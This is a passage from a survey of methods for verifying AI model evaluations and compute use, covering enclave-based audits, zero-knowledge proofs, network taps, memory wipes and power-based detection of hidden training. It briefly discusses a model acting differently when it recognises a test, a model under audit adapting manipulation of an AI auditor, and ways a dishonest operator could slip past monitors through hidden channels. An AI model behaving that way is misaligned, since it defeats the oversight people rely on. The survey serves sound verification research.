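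The trials are still an important advance because they show that a large developer will put a commercial model into such an arrangement. They don't show that an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating could rely on the arrangement. They also don't establish how much computing overhead the protection adds, because Trask and colleagues took their figure of less than 5% from an earlier Nvidia publication. Trask and colleagues published no test scores. They expect legal agreements and code review to delay future evaluations more than computing costs will.

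In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined. The agreement will inform voluntary standards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

### Looking inside a much larger model

Evaluators often want to see a model's internal values as well as its answers, because those values may reveal an ability that the answers hide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators can only send prompts and read the output. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested whether an enclave could give evaluators deeper access without exposing the weights.

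McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. The trial ran on their company's enclave platform and used GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. A tool from the UK institute copied out internal values as the model ran. With the tool attached, the enclave's protection added 33–38% to the running time, compared with about 7% for GLM-5.1 in normal use.

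Protection slows a job more when the tool is attached, because the tool prevents the CPU from bundling its commands to the GPU. On another model, a job took 3.5 times as long as normal with the tool alone, and almost five times as long with both the tool and protection. An evaluator could accept that delay for an audit of a few thousand prompts, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid much of it.

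GLM-5.1 still fits on one server, but Trask and colleagues expect larger models to need enclaves that span many servers. Nobody has yet tried a confidential evaluation at that scale.

### Certifying a score with zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can also certify a test score without an enclave, using a zero-knowledge proof like the one Liang and colleagues designed. South and colleagues had proposed such certificates in 2024, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs*.

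At first this was practical only for small models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an early auditing system that handled MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million parameters, and the paper's own experiments used no larger model. FlashProve now proves answers from a model with 400 billion parameters, about 100,000 times as many.

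FlashProve is well suited to multiple-choice tests because its default proof covers a single token, which is enough to answer A, B, C or D. At the speed reported for FlashProve, one H100 could prove the answers to 1,000 questions of about 1,000 tokens each in less than three hours. The proofs would fill about 19 gigabytes. This is practical for an occasional audit, though the score would apply to the integer version of the model.

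But the proofs protect only the developer's secret. The developer has to see the questions to run the model and prove the answers. The method therefore suits public benchmarks and tests that an evaluator is willing to discard after one use, but not questions that are classified or expensive to replace.

Private inference could also hide the questions, but at the speed of Pal and colleagues' system, generating 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about four months. For now, an enclave is the only practical way to keep both a large model and a long test secret.

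### What a certified score leaves open

A signed score shows that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test, but not that the test measures the danger a regulator cares about. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the benchmark didn't find a critical weakness. Experts wrote AILuminate's prompts to be clear-cut and easy to grade, which real attempts at misuse often aren't. Keeping a test secret can make this problem worse, because outside researchers can't check it for mistakes.

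A model may also behave differently when nobody is testing it. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that changed how they behaved during emissions tests. Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training on them, but a model could still recognise that a prompt looks like a test. Access to internal values might expose such a model, although no method does so reliably.

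Good testers also change their questions in response to the answers, which is difficult if both sides have to approve every new piece of code. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff received the model's answers and graded them themselves, so they could have used those answers to write a second batch of prompts. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting an AI auditor inside the enclave, where it can ask follow-up questions without anyone outside seeing the secret material. The system chains the hashes of the questions and answers, starting from a hash of the material under audit.

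In the *Agentic Witnessing* experiments, the auditor examined software projects. The auditor's main weakness was that a project's files could contain instructions meant to manipulate it. Because the files are hashed at the start, a cheater has to plant these instructions before seeing any questions. A language model under test would have an advantage over fixed files because it could adapt its manipulation to each question.

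### How much the results leak

Every result that leaves the enclave reveals something about the secrets inside. A score on 500 questions has 501 possible values, so it reveals at most about 9 bits. A dishonest evaluator could write a scoring program that hides pieces of the weights in the score, but would need more than three billion audits to extract a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters. Releasing the model's full answers reveals much more, but only what a paying customer could learn from the same prompts.

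A model's internal values are far more revealing. Someone who saw the exact inputs and outputs of a weight matrix with 16,384 columns, over about 16,384 tokens of varied text, could recover the whole matrix by solving linear equations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore proposes controlling what leaves the enclave to limit how much an evaluator can extract. For example, the evaluator might receive a statistic calculated from the internal values but not the values themselves.

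Repeated scores also help a developer learn about the test. The developer could submit a version that refuses every question about cyberattacks and infer from the change in score how many such questions there are. It could also submit many versions and publish the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard. If 27 equally good models each had a 50% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, independently, the highest score would typically be about 4.5 percentage points above the models' true ability.

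The evaluator can limit this because nobody can run the secret test without the evaluator's cooperation. It can restrict the number of attempts, publish all the results, use new questions each time, or tell the developer only whether the model passed.

### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

An audit protects users only if they get the model that the evaluator tested. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that testing the deployed model's behaviour can't establish this, because a different version may give similar answers. The signed score provides a better link between the tested and deployed models because it includes the hash of the tested weights.

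In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the deployed model runs in an enclave too. The enclave downloads the audit result from the public log, hashes the weights the developer loads, and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the audit result. The processor then signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit score. After a crash, the operator of a self-driving car could use this record to show in court that the model driving the car had passed its audit. If the provider doesn't serve the model in an enclave, a regulator could use recomputation or zero-knowledge proofs to check that the served answers came from the committed weights.

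A system's behaviour depends on more than its weights. A provider could keep the tested weights but change the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), remove a safety filter or give the model new tools. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. A safety certificate should cover at least these three components and any filters and tools the evaluator included in the test.

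Fine-tuning breaks the link between a model and its certificate because changing even one weight changes the model's hash. The new hash doesn't show whether the change was a harmless correction or training that removed the model's refusals. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that fine-tuning can strip out safeguards built into a model, while a platform's external filters may still work. Low-rank adaptation doesn't change the original weights, so if the enclave hashed only those, a heavily modified model would still match its certificate.

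An attestation of the fine-tuning, like the one Aguirre and Millet demonstrated, would establish the new model's origin, but the old test score might no longer apply. The safest rule is to require a new test for every new hash, which is feasible when the test is automatic and both sides have already approved the code. But developers update their models often, and each retest gives them another score they can use to learn about the secret questions, so the evaluator would need a large supply of new questions.

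## Showing that no undeclared computation took place

The methods described so far can verify only work that the prover declares. Showing that no other work took place is harder, because the verifier has to account for everything the hardware did, including anything the prover wants to hide.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and supplies valid proofs for the work of 90,000 of them. The other 10,000 could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about four months if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed.

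Undeclared compute can come from spare capacity on chips the verifier knows about, or from chips that nobody declared. Cryptography can help only with the known chips, because a hidden data centre produces no records to check. Finding one takes chip tracking, inspections and intelligence such as sales records, satellite images, unexplained electricity use and informants.

Hidden chips also limit the benefit of tightening checks on known ones. If 1% of the world's AI chips were hidden, and verification made secret training on the rest a thousand times slower, the hidden chips could still do about ten times as much secret training as all the known ones.

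### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

Secret work in a known data centre is of little use to the prover until the results leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, therefore propose to record everything that crosses the boundary. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, builds this idea into a complete system:

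1. Network taps on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world collect the passing packets into groups and hash each group.
2. The taps send only the hashes to the verifier. The prover receives the same hashes, and both sides note when they arrive.
3. The prover keeps the data behind the hashes, with a record of which computation produced which part.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
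5. The prover feeds the matching data into a sealed facility, which checks the data against the hashes and reruns the declared computation.
6. The facility reports whether everything matched and reveals as little else as possible.

Under this system, the prover must account for every outgoing packet with declared work. If the prover sent out the weights from a secret training run, no declared prompt and model would reproduce those packets, and enough random checks would probably detect them.

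In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the prover has to supply both prompts and both answers so that the facility can rebuild the same 150 packets. Covering fewer packets with each hash reduces the recomputation for each check but means storing more hashes. With one hash a month, a single check would require rerunning a month of work.

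Very small groups would also reveal the prover's data. If each hash covered one token, the verifier could hash every token in the model's vocabulary, typically around 200,000, and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could guess any sensible phrase of up to six tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

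The prover can afford to store the data. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, the paper estimates a year's output at 1,260 petabytes. This assumes that each token is sent separately in a 200-byte wrapper, which is wasteful. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

### Checking the taps without a shared chip

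A tap handles customers' data and business secrets, so the prover has to be sure it sends out only hashes. The verifier has to be sure the prover hasn't altered those hashes. Rival states are unlikely to agree on a chip that both trust, so the design lets each side use its own processors and check the other's.

It does this with fibre splitters. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so that light travelling along one also enters the other. A splitter contains no electronics that could hide a malicious program, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

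The verifier's processor computes the hashes and sends them along a fibre. A splitter gives a copy to the prover, which compares it with hashes it has computed itself. The verifier's processor could still hide a message in the timing of its signals or in some property of the light. The fibre therefore leads to a device that the prover controls. This device converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on with its own timing. Another splitter returns a copy of this output to the verifier's processor, which checks that the device has not changed the hashes.

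Network packets leaving the cluster have fields, such as port numbers, whose values are largely arbitrary, so a prover could use them to carry hidden messages. To prevent this, a device called an active warden overwrites these fields with random numbers. If the prover or the verifier chose these numbers alone, it could use them to send messages. Instead, each side commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and the warden combines the two.

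Cankaya applies the same principle to the sealed facility. At least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, receive the same data, and nothing leaves the facility until their verdicts agree. Each party can run the heavy computation on ordinary GPUs that it doesn't trust. A small, secure device gives the GPU the inputs but not the prover's claimed output, so a compromised GPU can't fake a match. The device then compares the two outputs itself.

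A prover that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright. If a rerun gives a different output or the clusters' results don't match, the two sides have to investigate. The verifier's cluster could also be rigged to produce mismatches, each of which would leak one bit. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. Cankaya leaves open how an investigation would distinguish a fault from fraud.

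### What can still get out

Cankaya and colleagues estimated how much information a prover could smuggle past the taps. The figures for answers and failures assume a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity:

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens in the model's answers | 40 megabits per second | Make reruns exact |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Fix the order |
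| Number of packets sent every 10 milliseconds | About 2 kilobits per second per link | Fix the number |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day | Look for unusual failure rates |

At 40 megabits per second, the prover could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Under Rinberg and colleagues' limit, the same leak would take 200 days, but that figure is for a much smaller flow of answers. The prover can leak data this way because the verifier has to tolerate small differences between honest reruns. Cankaya argues that the facility could reproduce the original rounding exactly if the prover recorded details such as the batch size, the software version and how it split the model between chips. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a 4-billion-parameter model and says it doesn't require the prover to slow its work.

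Smaller channels matter if the secret work has a short answer. A kilobit a day is about 125 bytes, too little to steal a model but enough for a password or a one-line conclusion. A hidden model could spend all day on a military problem and send out only its recommendation. The taps make it hard to get the results of secret work out, but they don't prevent the work. The prover can also still send hidden messages in, because a prompt can contain almost anything.

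Data could bypass the taps, for example by radio or through the power cables. Guards and inspectors would have to look for hidden transmitters, and the verifier could add filters and jamming equipment. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below a few kilobits per second is far more realistic than eliminating them.

Training is harder to monitor than inference. For inference, the taps can surround a group of a few hundred chips that exchange little except text and files with the outside. A training run may need taps around the whole cluster or on the much faster links inside it. Engineers are still testing whether taps on those faster links are practical.

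Much of the technology is already in use. Stock exchanges tap their networks to timestamp trades, and researchers have built an active warden for links of 100 gigabits per second. Nobody has yet built the full gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Filling the memory with noise

The verifier can limit secret work inside the boundary by occupying the memory that work would need. In a memory challenge, the verifier fills the memory with random numbers, which the prover can't compress. It then asks for the contents of random addresses and times the answers. If the prover has replaced some of the data, it can't supply the original contents of those addresses.

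For example, a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. The 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 gigabytes and wouldn't fit even on an empty server, but a 4-bit copy takes about 200 gigabytes and would fit. If the verifier's data must fill 600 gigabytes, only 40 are free, which is too little for the 4-bit copy. To make room for it, the prover would have to overwrite more than a quarter of the verifier's data, and the verifier would detect this about 95% of the time by asking ten random questions about the data.

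A prover could still spread a model over many servers, but the 16-bit version would need 21 servers instead of two. Training needs more memory than inference, often about 16 bytes per parameter, so a server with 40 free gigabytes could train a model with at most about 2.5 billion parameters.

The timing matters because the prover could keep the random data somewhere else and fetch it when asked. According to Cankaya, a server's main memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds, another server's memory responds over a fast network in one or two, and even a very fast disk takes about three. A device right next to the server should be able to measure these differences, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

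A server whose memory is full of random data can't do useful work. So while the server runs a declared model, the verifier could fill only the memory that the model doesn't need and also query the server about the declared weights, or it could wipe the whole memory from time to time.

### How long a wipe takes

A secret training run gradually builds up new weights in memory. If the verifier has the memory erased and then allows only approved data back in, the prover loses this progress unless it has secretly copied the weights elsewhere. A proof of secure erasure is a memory challenge that covers all the memory at once. If the disks were wiped one after another, the prover could move its secret data to a disk that the verifier had already checked.

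*Memory Wipes* describes experiments by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm that works on AI verification. The verifier would need two to three hours to send enough random data over a typical fast network link to fill the 500 terabytes in a rack, so Amodo has the machine generate the data from a short seed instead. The prover could then cheat by keeping only the seed and recomputing any value when asked.

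To prevent this, the machine fills its memory with labels that depend on one another:

L(n) = H(n ∥ L(p₁) ∥ … ∥ L(pₖ))

Here L(n) is the label for location n, H is a hash function, and p₁ to pₖ are other locations whose labels the machine must calculate first. An honest prover reads the requested label from memory, but a prover that is missing the label has to recompute it along with many of the labels it depends on. In Amodo's set-up, the prover has one millisecond to answer, enough time for its processor to calculate about 40,900 hashes. The verifier asks only for labels that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recompute.

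The machine also has to calculate many labels that it doesn't keep. If Amodo treated 130 gigabytes of memory as a single network of labels, the machine would have to calculate about 2,000 times as many labels as fit in the memory, and the wipe would take more than 60 hours. Dividing the memory into small chunks makes the wipe much faster. Amodo estimates, from measurements on a server with H200 GPUs, that it could wipe the memory in one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system in 43 minutes, not counting disks.

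Amodo's note describes wiping only one complete machine, a Raspberry Pi, which is a tiny computer, with 2 gigabytes of memory and an attached disk. It reports no test on a rack, although others have cited it as showing that wiping a rack takes about 24 hours and leaves more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Amodo extrapolated the 24 hours from a one-terabyte disk in another machine. That disk slowed down sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about 95 minutes to fill, and Amodo multiplied this time for a system with 15 terabytes of storage. Writing to several disks in parallel might be much faster.

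An outside reader inferred the figure of 100 terabytes from a table in the note by adding up the spare storage in a whole rack's solid-state drives. A computer can't normally reach this storage, but a prover could perhaps gain access to it by rewriting the drives' firmware. Amodo expects that less than one gigabyte will be unwipeable, an estimate that seems to exclude the spare storage. The simplest solution may be to keep disks outside the monitored racks, which would also avoid the slowest part of the wipe.

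Even 43 minutes may be too long. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three conditions, and its author would need at least one to be met to be confident that checks on inference could substantially slow secret training. Verifiers would have to wipe the memory every few minutes, account for more than 95% of the computation with proofs of work or memory, or reduce leaks through the model's answers to less than 0.01% of capacity. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these conditions.

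### Using up the spare computing power

A proof of work occupies a chip's processing power, just as a memory challenge occupies its memory. The verifier sets a calculation that takes a known amount of work, with a deadline that the chip can meet only by running at nearly full speed. The chip then has little capacity left for anything else.

A proof is useful only if it covers nearly all of a chip's capacity. If proofs accounted for 95% of the capacity of 100,000 chips, the remaining 5% would equal the capacity of 5,000 chips. Generating text is a particular problem because chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory, which often leaves more than half of their arithmetic capacity idle. The operator would have to fill that idle capacity with pointless calculations, which would waste electricity and could slow the declared work. These ideas are at an early stage, and *Notes on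 software-based compute usage verification*, which explores them, warns that it probably contains major errors.

Governments could also cut the fast cables between servers, which is a much cruder method. Servers that train a model together constantly exchange large updates to its weights, while servers that answer prompts mostly send and receive text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments with a year to prepare could securely remove these connections or limit them to 100 kilobits per second. At that speed, sending one terabyte of weights would take about two and a half years. But developers could reduce the slowdown by having each server work alone for longer and send compressed updates, which requires much less communication.

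### Measuring the current

A verifier can also check for secret training without trusting the prover's software, by measuring the electricity that chips use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of an H200 GPU and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The GPU was sometimes idle and sometimes ran or trained a 168-million-parameter language model.

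Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and fitted a detector only to permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and idling). The detector flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of prohibited training. Kimpson tried to hide training in five ways, including alternating it with inference, running both at once and lowering the chip's power limit. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows.

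In a test of continuous monitoring, the detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, some only five seconds long. Half of the alarms came within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The test included less than half an hour of inference, which is too little to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour on a busy chip.

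The check also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the prover's own chips. Kimpson found that a mistake in this recording can be obvious or invisible. When the recording left out idling altogether, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so a verifier would quickly notice the problem.

Corrupt recordings are more dangerous. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in a 28-minute recording of permitted work would exceed it. Adding 90 seconds of training to that recording raised the threshold so far that the detector completely missed the best-hidden training run. The higher threshold caused no extra false alarms, so the verifier would see nothing wrong. Testing the detector with undisguised training wouldn't reveal the fault either, because it still flagged more than 99% of that training.

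While recording the permitted work, the verifier therefore has to make sure the prover can't train anything. It should also record on several days, since a monitor based on a short recording from one day flagged 29% of the text generation on other days as suspicious. Afterwards, it should test the monitor with training that is as well disguised as any it hopes to catch.

These results are promising, but they come from one GPU and one very small model, and Kimpson didn't adapt the disguises to the detector. An operator can shape a chip's power use, for example by changing the size of the matrix multiplications. Detectors trained on examples of prohibited work have struggled with some disguises. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a detector that was 97% accurate on unfamiliar kinds of model but caught only 48–88% of training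 in which low-rank adaptation was diluted with other work, a disguise Kimpson didn't test. A second test raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy on nine types of GPU, but only 43–87% on the hardest disguised cases. The method uses readings from the chips' own sensors. A prover might falsify these readings, a weakness that an external meter avoids.

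Disguises also use up some of the prover's computing power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for hidden training in simulated power readings for a data centre. Their best disguise was still undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more computation to train the model equally well. A prover that fears exposure would probably find those odds unattractive.

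An alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike the declared work. The monitor also raised alarms for ordinary scientific calculations, so an alarm could mean that the prover trained a forbidden model or just forgot to declare a harmless program. Inspectors would have to follow up each alarm, perhaps by asking the prover to rerun the work in the sealed facility.

### The first pilots

In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200s, combining network taps with DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' recomputation test. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power measurements and memory wipes, and it hosted the GPU that Kimpson used.

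Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so its findings should be more informative than a demonstration designed by the system's developers. RAND has published research on verifying AI agreements but doesn't appear to have announced a pilot.

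## What happens if a hardness assumption or a proof system fails

Unlike an electrical current sensor, commitments, signatures and proofs rely on the assumption that the prover can't solve certain mathematical problems, so a mathematical discovery could break them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected schemes, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newest US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

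### What each method rests on

| What has to hold | Methods that need it | What a dishonest prover could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Commitments, Merkle trees, exact replay, network taps, enclave measurements, hash-based proofs | Show the verifier different data from what it committed to |
| Nobody can compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | Most digital signatures, including those of enclaves; proofs with elliptic-curve commitments | Forge signatures and proofs |
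| A false claim spoils as much of the encoded data as designers assume | Hash-based proofs | Pass the spot checks more often than designers calculated |
| A hash can replace the verifier's random choices | Every proof that the prover writes alone | Fit a false statement to the challenge |
| Manufacturers have kept their signing keys secret | Enclaves | Sign a report for software that never ran |

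An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. A private key is a number k, and the public key is kG, a fixed point G added to itself k times. Computing kG takes a few hundred additions, even when k has 256 bits. Recovering k from kG is the discrete logarithm problem, and the best published attack on a good 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

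The most famous hardness assumption to fall in 2026 was about 3-SAT, a puzzle with variables that can be true or false. Given a formula such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)

the task is to find out whether some choice of values makes every bracket true. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. A cleverer algorithm might lower c, but the time would still grow exponentially.

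In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm and a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day later. The theorist Lance Fortnow, writing on his blog in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a minor factor, as

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

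The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can be right. But it shrinks extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and take logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

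The new algorithm would not make SHA-256 collisions easier to find. Finding a collision can be written as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would need tens of thousands of variables to describe every step of the two hash computations. For 50,000 variables the fraction is about 1, so the algorithm would take around 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, whereas plain guessing takes 2¹²⁸. Fortnow points out that translating other hard problems into 3-SAT, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, also creates too many variables for the algorithm to help.

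The hypothesis also concerned the hardest formulas as n grows without limit. SHA-256 is one fixed function, and its users need practically every attempt to find a collision to fail, including attempts on easy-looking inputs. SHA-256 could have been broken even if the hypothesis were true, or secure even if it were false.

Still, the refutation should lower confidence somewhat, because it weakens the usual reason for believing that a problem is hard. William Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, writes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that many people's failure to find a fast algorithm is worth noting but isn't mathematical evidence. Cryptography relies on the same kind of record of failed attempts. In this case the record lasted 27 years before models from two companies independently broke it.

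Others soon tried the new method on cryptography. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, derives an attack on some of the problems behind post-quantum encryption. The attack has no practical use because it would start to beat older attacks only at astronomical formula sizes.

Scott Aaronson's comments show how quickly the outlook changed. In early October, after OpenAI had released several hundred other results, he wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications. By the end of November, in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), he called another AI discovery a huge development in cryptanalysis, though not an imminent danger.

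SHA-256 has a better record than the hypothesis because cryptographers have spent two decades attacking that function in particular. AI companies could strengthen that record by reporting their failed attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) urges them to disclose what they tried to break, what resisted and how much effort they spent.

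### If P equalled NP

No one knows whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Hash collisions and forged signatures are quick to check, so if P equalled NP, there would be an efficient method for finding them.

"Efficient" here means only that the algorithm runs in polynomial time. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps qualifies, even though that is 2⁸⁰⁰ steps for n = 256. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, therefore stresses that the consequences would depend on how fast the algorithm was. A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't establish that SHA-256 is hard to break, because it would show only that some instances of NP problems are hard.

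A practical algorithm would destroy commitments, signatures, attestations and short proofs all at once. Some checks would survive:

- Rerunning a computation, if the verifier already holds the data and doesn't depend on a hash to fix it.
- Sumcheck with a live verifier that can do the final check itself. A cheat's chance depends only on how many points two polynomials share.
- Memory challenges with truly random numbers, because no algorithm can compress noise.

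A network tap could also keep working with a different kind of fingerprint. It would treat the traffic as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluate the polynomial at a secret random point. For a terabyte split into 16-byte blocks, with arithmetic in a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the probability that a substitute file would match is below 10⁻²⁷, however much computing power the prover has. But the verifier would have to keep the point and the fingerprint secret until the prover handed over the data, and the check would convince only the verifier.

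### A proof system that accepted false statements

Two failures in 2025 were much closer to the systems that prove neural network computations. The first involved the Fiat–Shamir step, which replaces the verifier's next random number with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. This should be safe if the hash is as unpredictable as a live verifier's random numbers.

Cryptographers showed that deriving challenges from a hash function isn't always safe by producing accepted proofs of false statements in a standard proof system based on sumcheck. Their attack works with any hash function. The earlier sumcheck example helps explain how. The false polynomial, 5 + 14X + 10X², and the true one, 4 + 15X + 10X², agree at X = 1, so the false claim would pass the check if the challenge happened to be 1.

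The prover can't make the hash equal a chosen value, but it may be able to choose a computation whose false and true polynomials agree at whatever value the hash gives. The attack builds the hash function into the program being proved, so the program can calculate the challenge and then produce a wrong output that passes the check at that point. An attacker could also take any program, rewrite it without changing what it does, and "prove" that the new version gave whatever output the attacker liked.

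An ordinary language model doesn't contain a hash function, so this attack doesn't apply to a proof about a standard, public architecture. The danger is greater when the developer writes the program and keeps it secret, as in some designs for proving training. A verifier should then require evidence that the program uses only approved operations.

Designers can also choose a challenge hash that takes more consecutive steps than the program can perform. This should add little to the proving time, because hashing is a small part of the work. But this defense conflicts with recursion, which shrinks a proof by proving that a verifier accepted it. The verifier computes the challenge hash, so a recursive proof has to include that computation.

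The most thorough repair is to go back to a live verifier that sends its own random numbers. That would be impractical for a public blockchain with thousands of users, but a regulator could do it. The proof would take longer, and only the regulator could rely on the transcript. A Sable proof involves about half a million random choices. If each needed its own 50-millisecond exchange, the proof would take an extra seven hours, although the regulator could send many of the numbers together.

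### A conjecture that set the number of checks

The second failure affected proofs that use hashes and error-correcting codes. In these proofs, the number of random positions the verifier must open depends on how much of the encoded data must be wrong if the claim is false.

For a common kind of code that doubles the length of the data, mathematicians had proved that a false claim spoils at least about 29% of the positions. Many designers assumed that the true figure was close to 50%, because this made proofs shorter. If a false claim spoils half the positions, opening one random position misses it with probability 0.5, and 128 openings reduce that chance to 2⁻¹²⁸. At 29%, each opening misses with probability 0.71, and the same security takes 256 openings.

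In 2025 researchers disproved the strongest version of the assumption. Their counterexamples lay near the 50% limit, so the true figure may still be well above 29%, and they didn't provide a way to forge proofs. The cautious repair is to use the proven figure of 29%. This roughly doubles the size of the part of the proof that contains the openings, but hardly changes the prover's time, because the prover spends most of it encoding and hashing.

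Skipping the repair is risky. With 128 openings, the proven bound on a prover's chance of cheating successfully is only 2⁻⁶⁴ per attempt. A prover working alone can retry in private, and a very well-funded one might manage 2⁶⁴ attempts if each took little enough computation.

### Mistakes in the code

Programming errors are a more likely cause of failure than either mathematics or protocol design. Consider the rounding step in a proof of inference. Multiplying 768 by 768 (0.75 by 0.75 in a format with ten fractional bits) gives 589,824, which the prover has to divide by 1,024. It supplies a quotient q and a remainder r and proves that

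589,824 = 1,024·q + r

The correct values are q = 576 and r = 0, but q = 500 and r = 77,824 also satisfy the equation 589,824 = 1,024q + r. The proof must also require that r lies between 0 and 1,023. If the programmer omits this condition, the prover can choose almost any result for every multiplication in the model.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal such a mistake, because honest proofs pass with or without the missing condition. Testers have to try to cheat, for instance by changing the weights and checking that the proof fails, which is how Xia and colleagues found the fault in the zkLLM code. Even experts can overlook these errors for years. In 2018 a cryptographer working on Zcash, a digital currency that uses zero-knowledge proofs, discovered a flaw that would have let anyone create counterfeit coins. It had been there since the currency launched in 2016.

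AI is making such flaws easier to find. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents generate many possible attacks on published designs and keep only those that survived exact tests. Eight designs failed, none because its underlying hardness assumption was broken. One was a commitment scheme in which a commitment could be opened to any message. In another, a hash used for signatures joined pieces of text without marking where each one ended, so two different messages had the same hash value. Regulators can use the same tools to audit a proof system, as can developers who want to cheat it.

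People also misuse sound tools. In November the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted the hash of a confidential paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. According to Aaronson, someone recovered the title with the help of two AI models, essentially by guessing every plausible wording. This worked because Hoskinson had left out the random string that protects a guessable text, not because anyone had broken the hash function.

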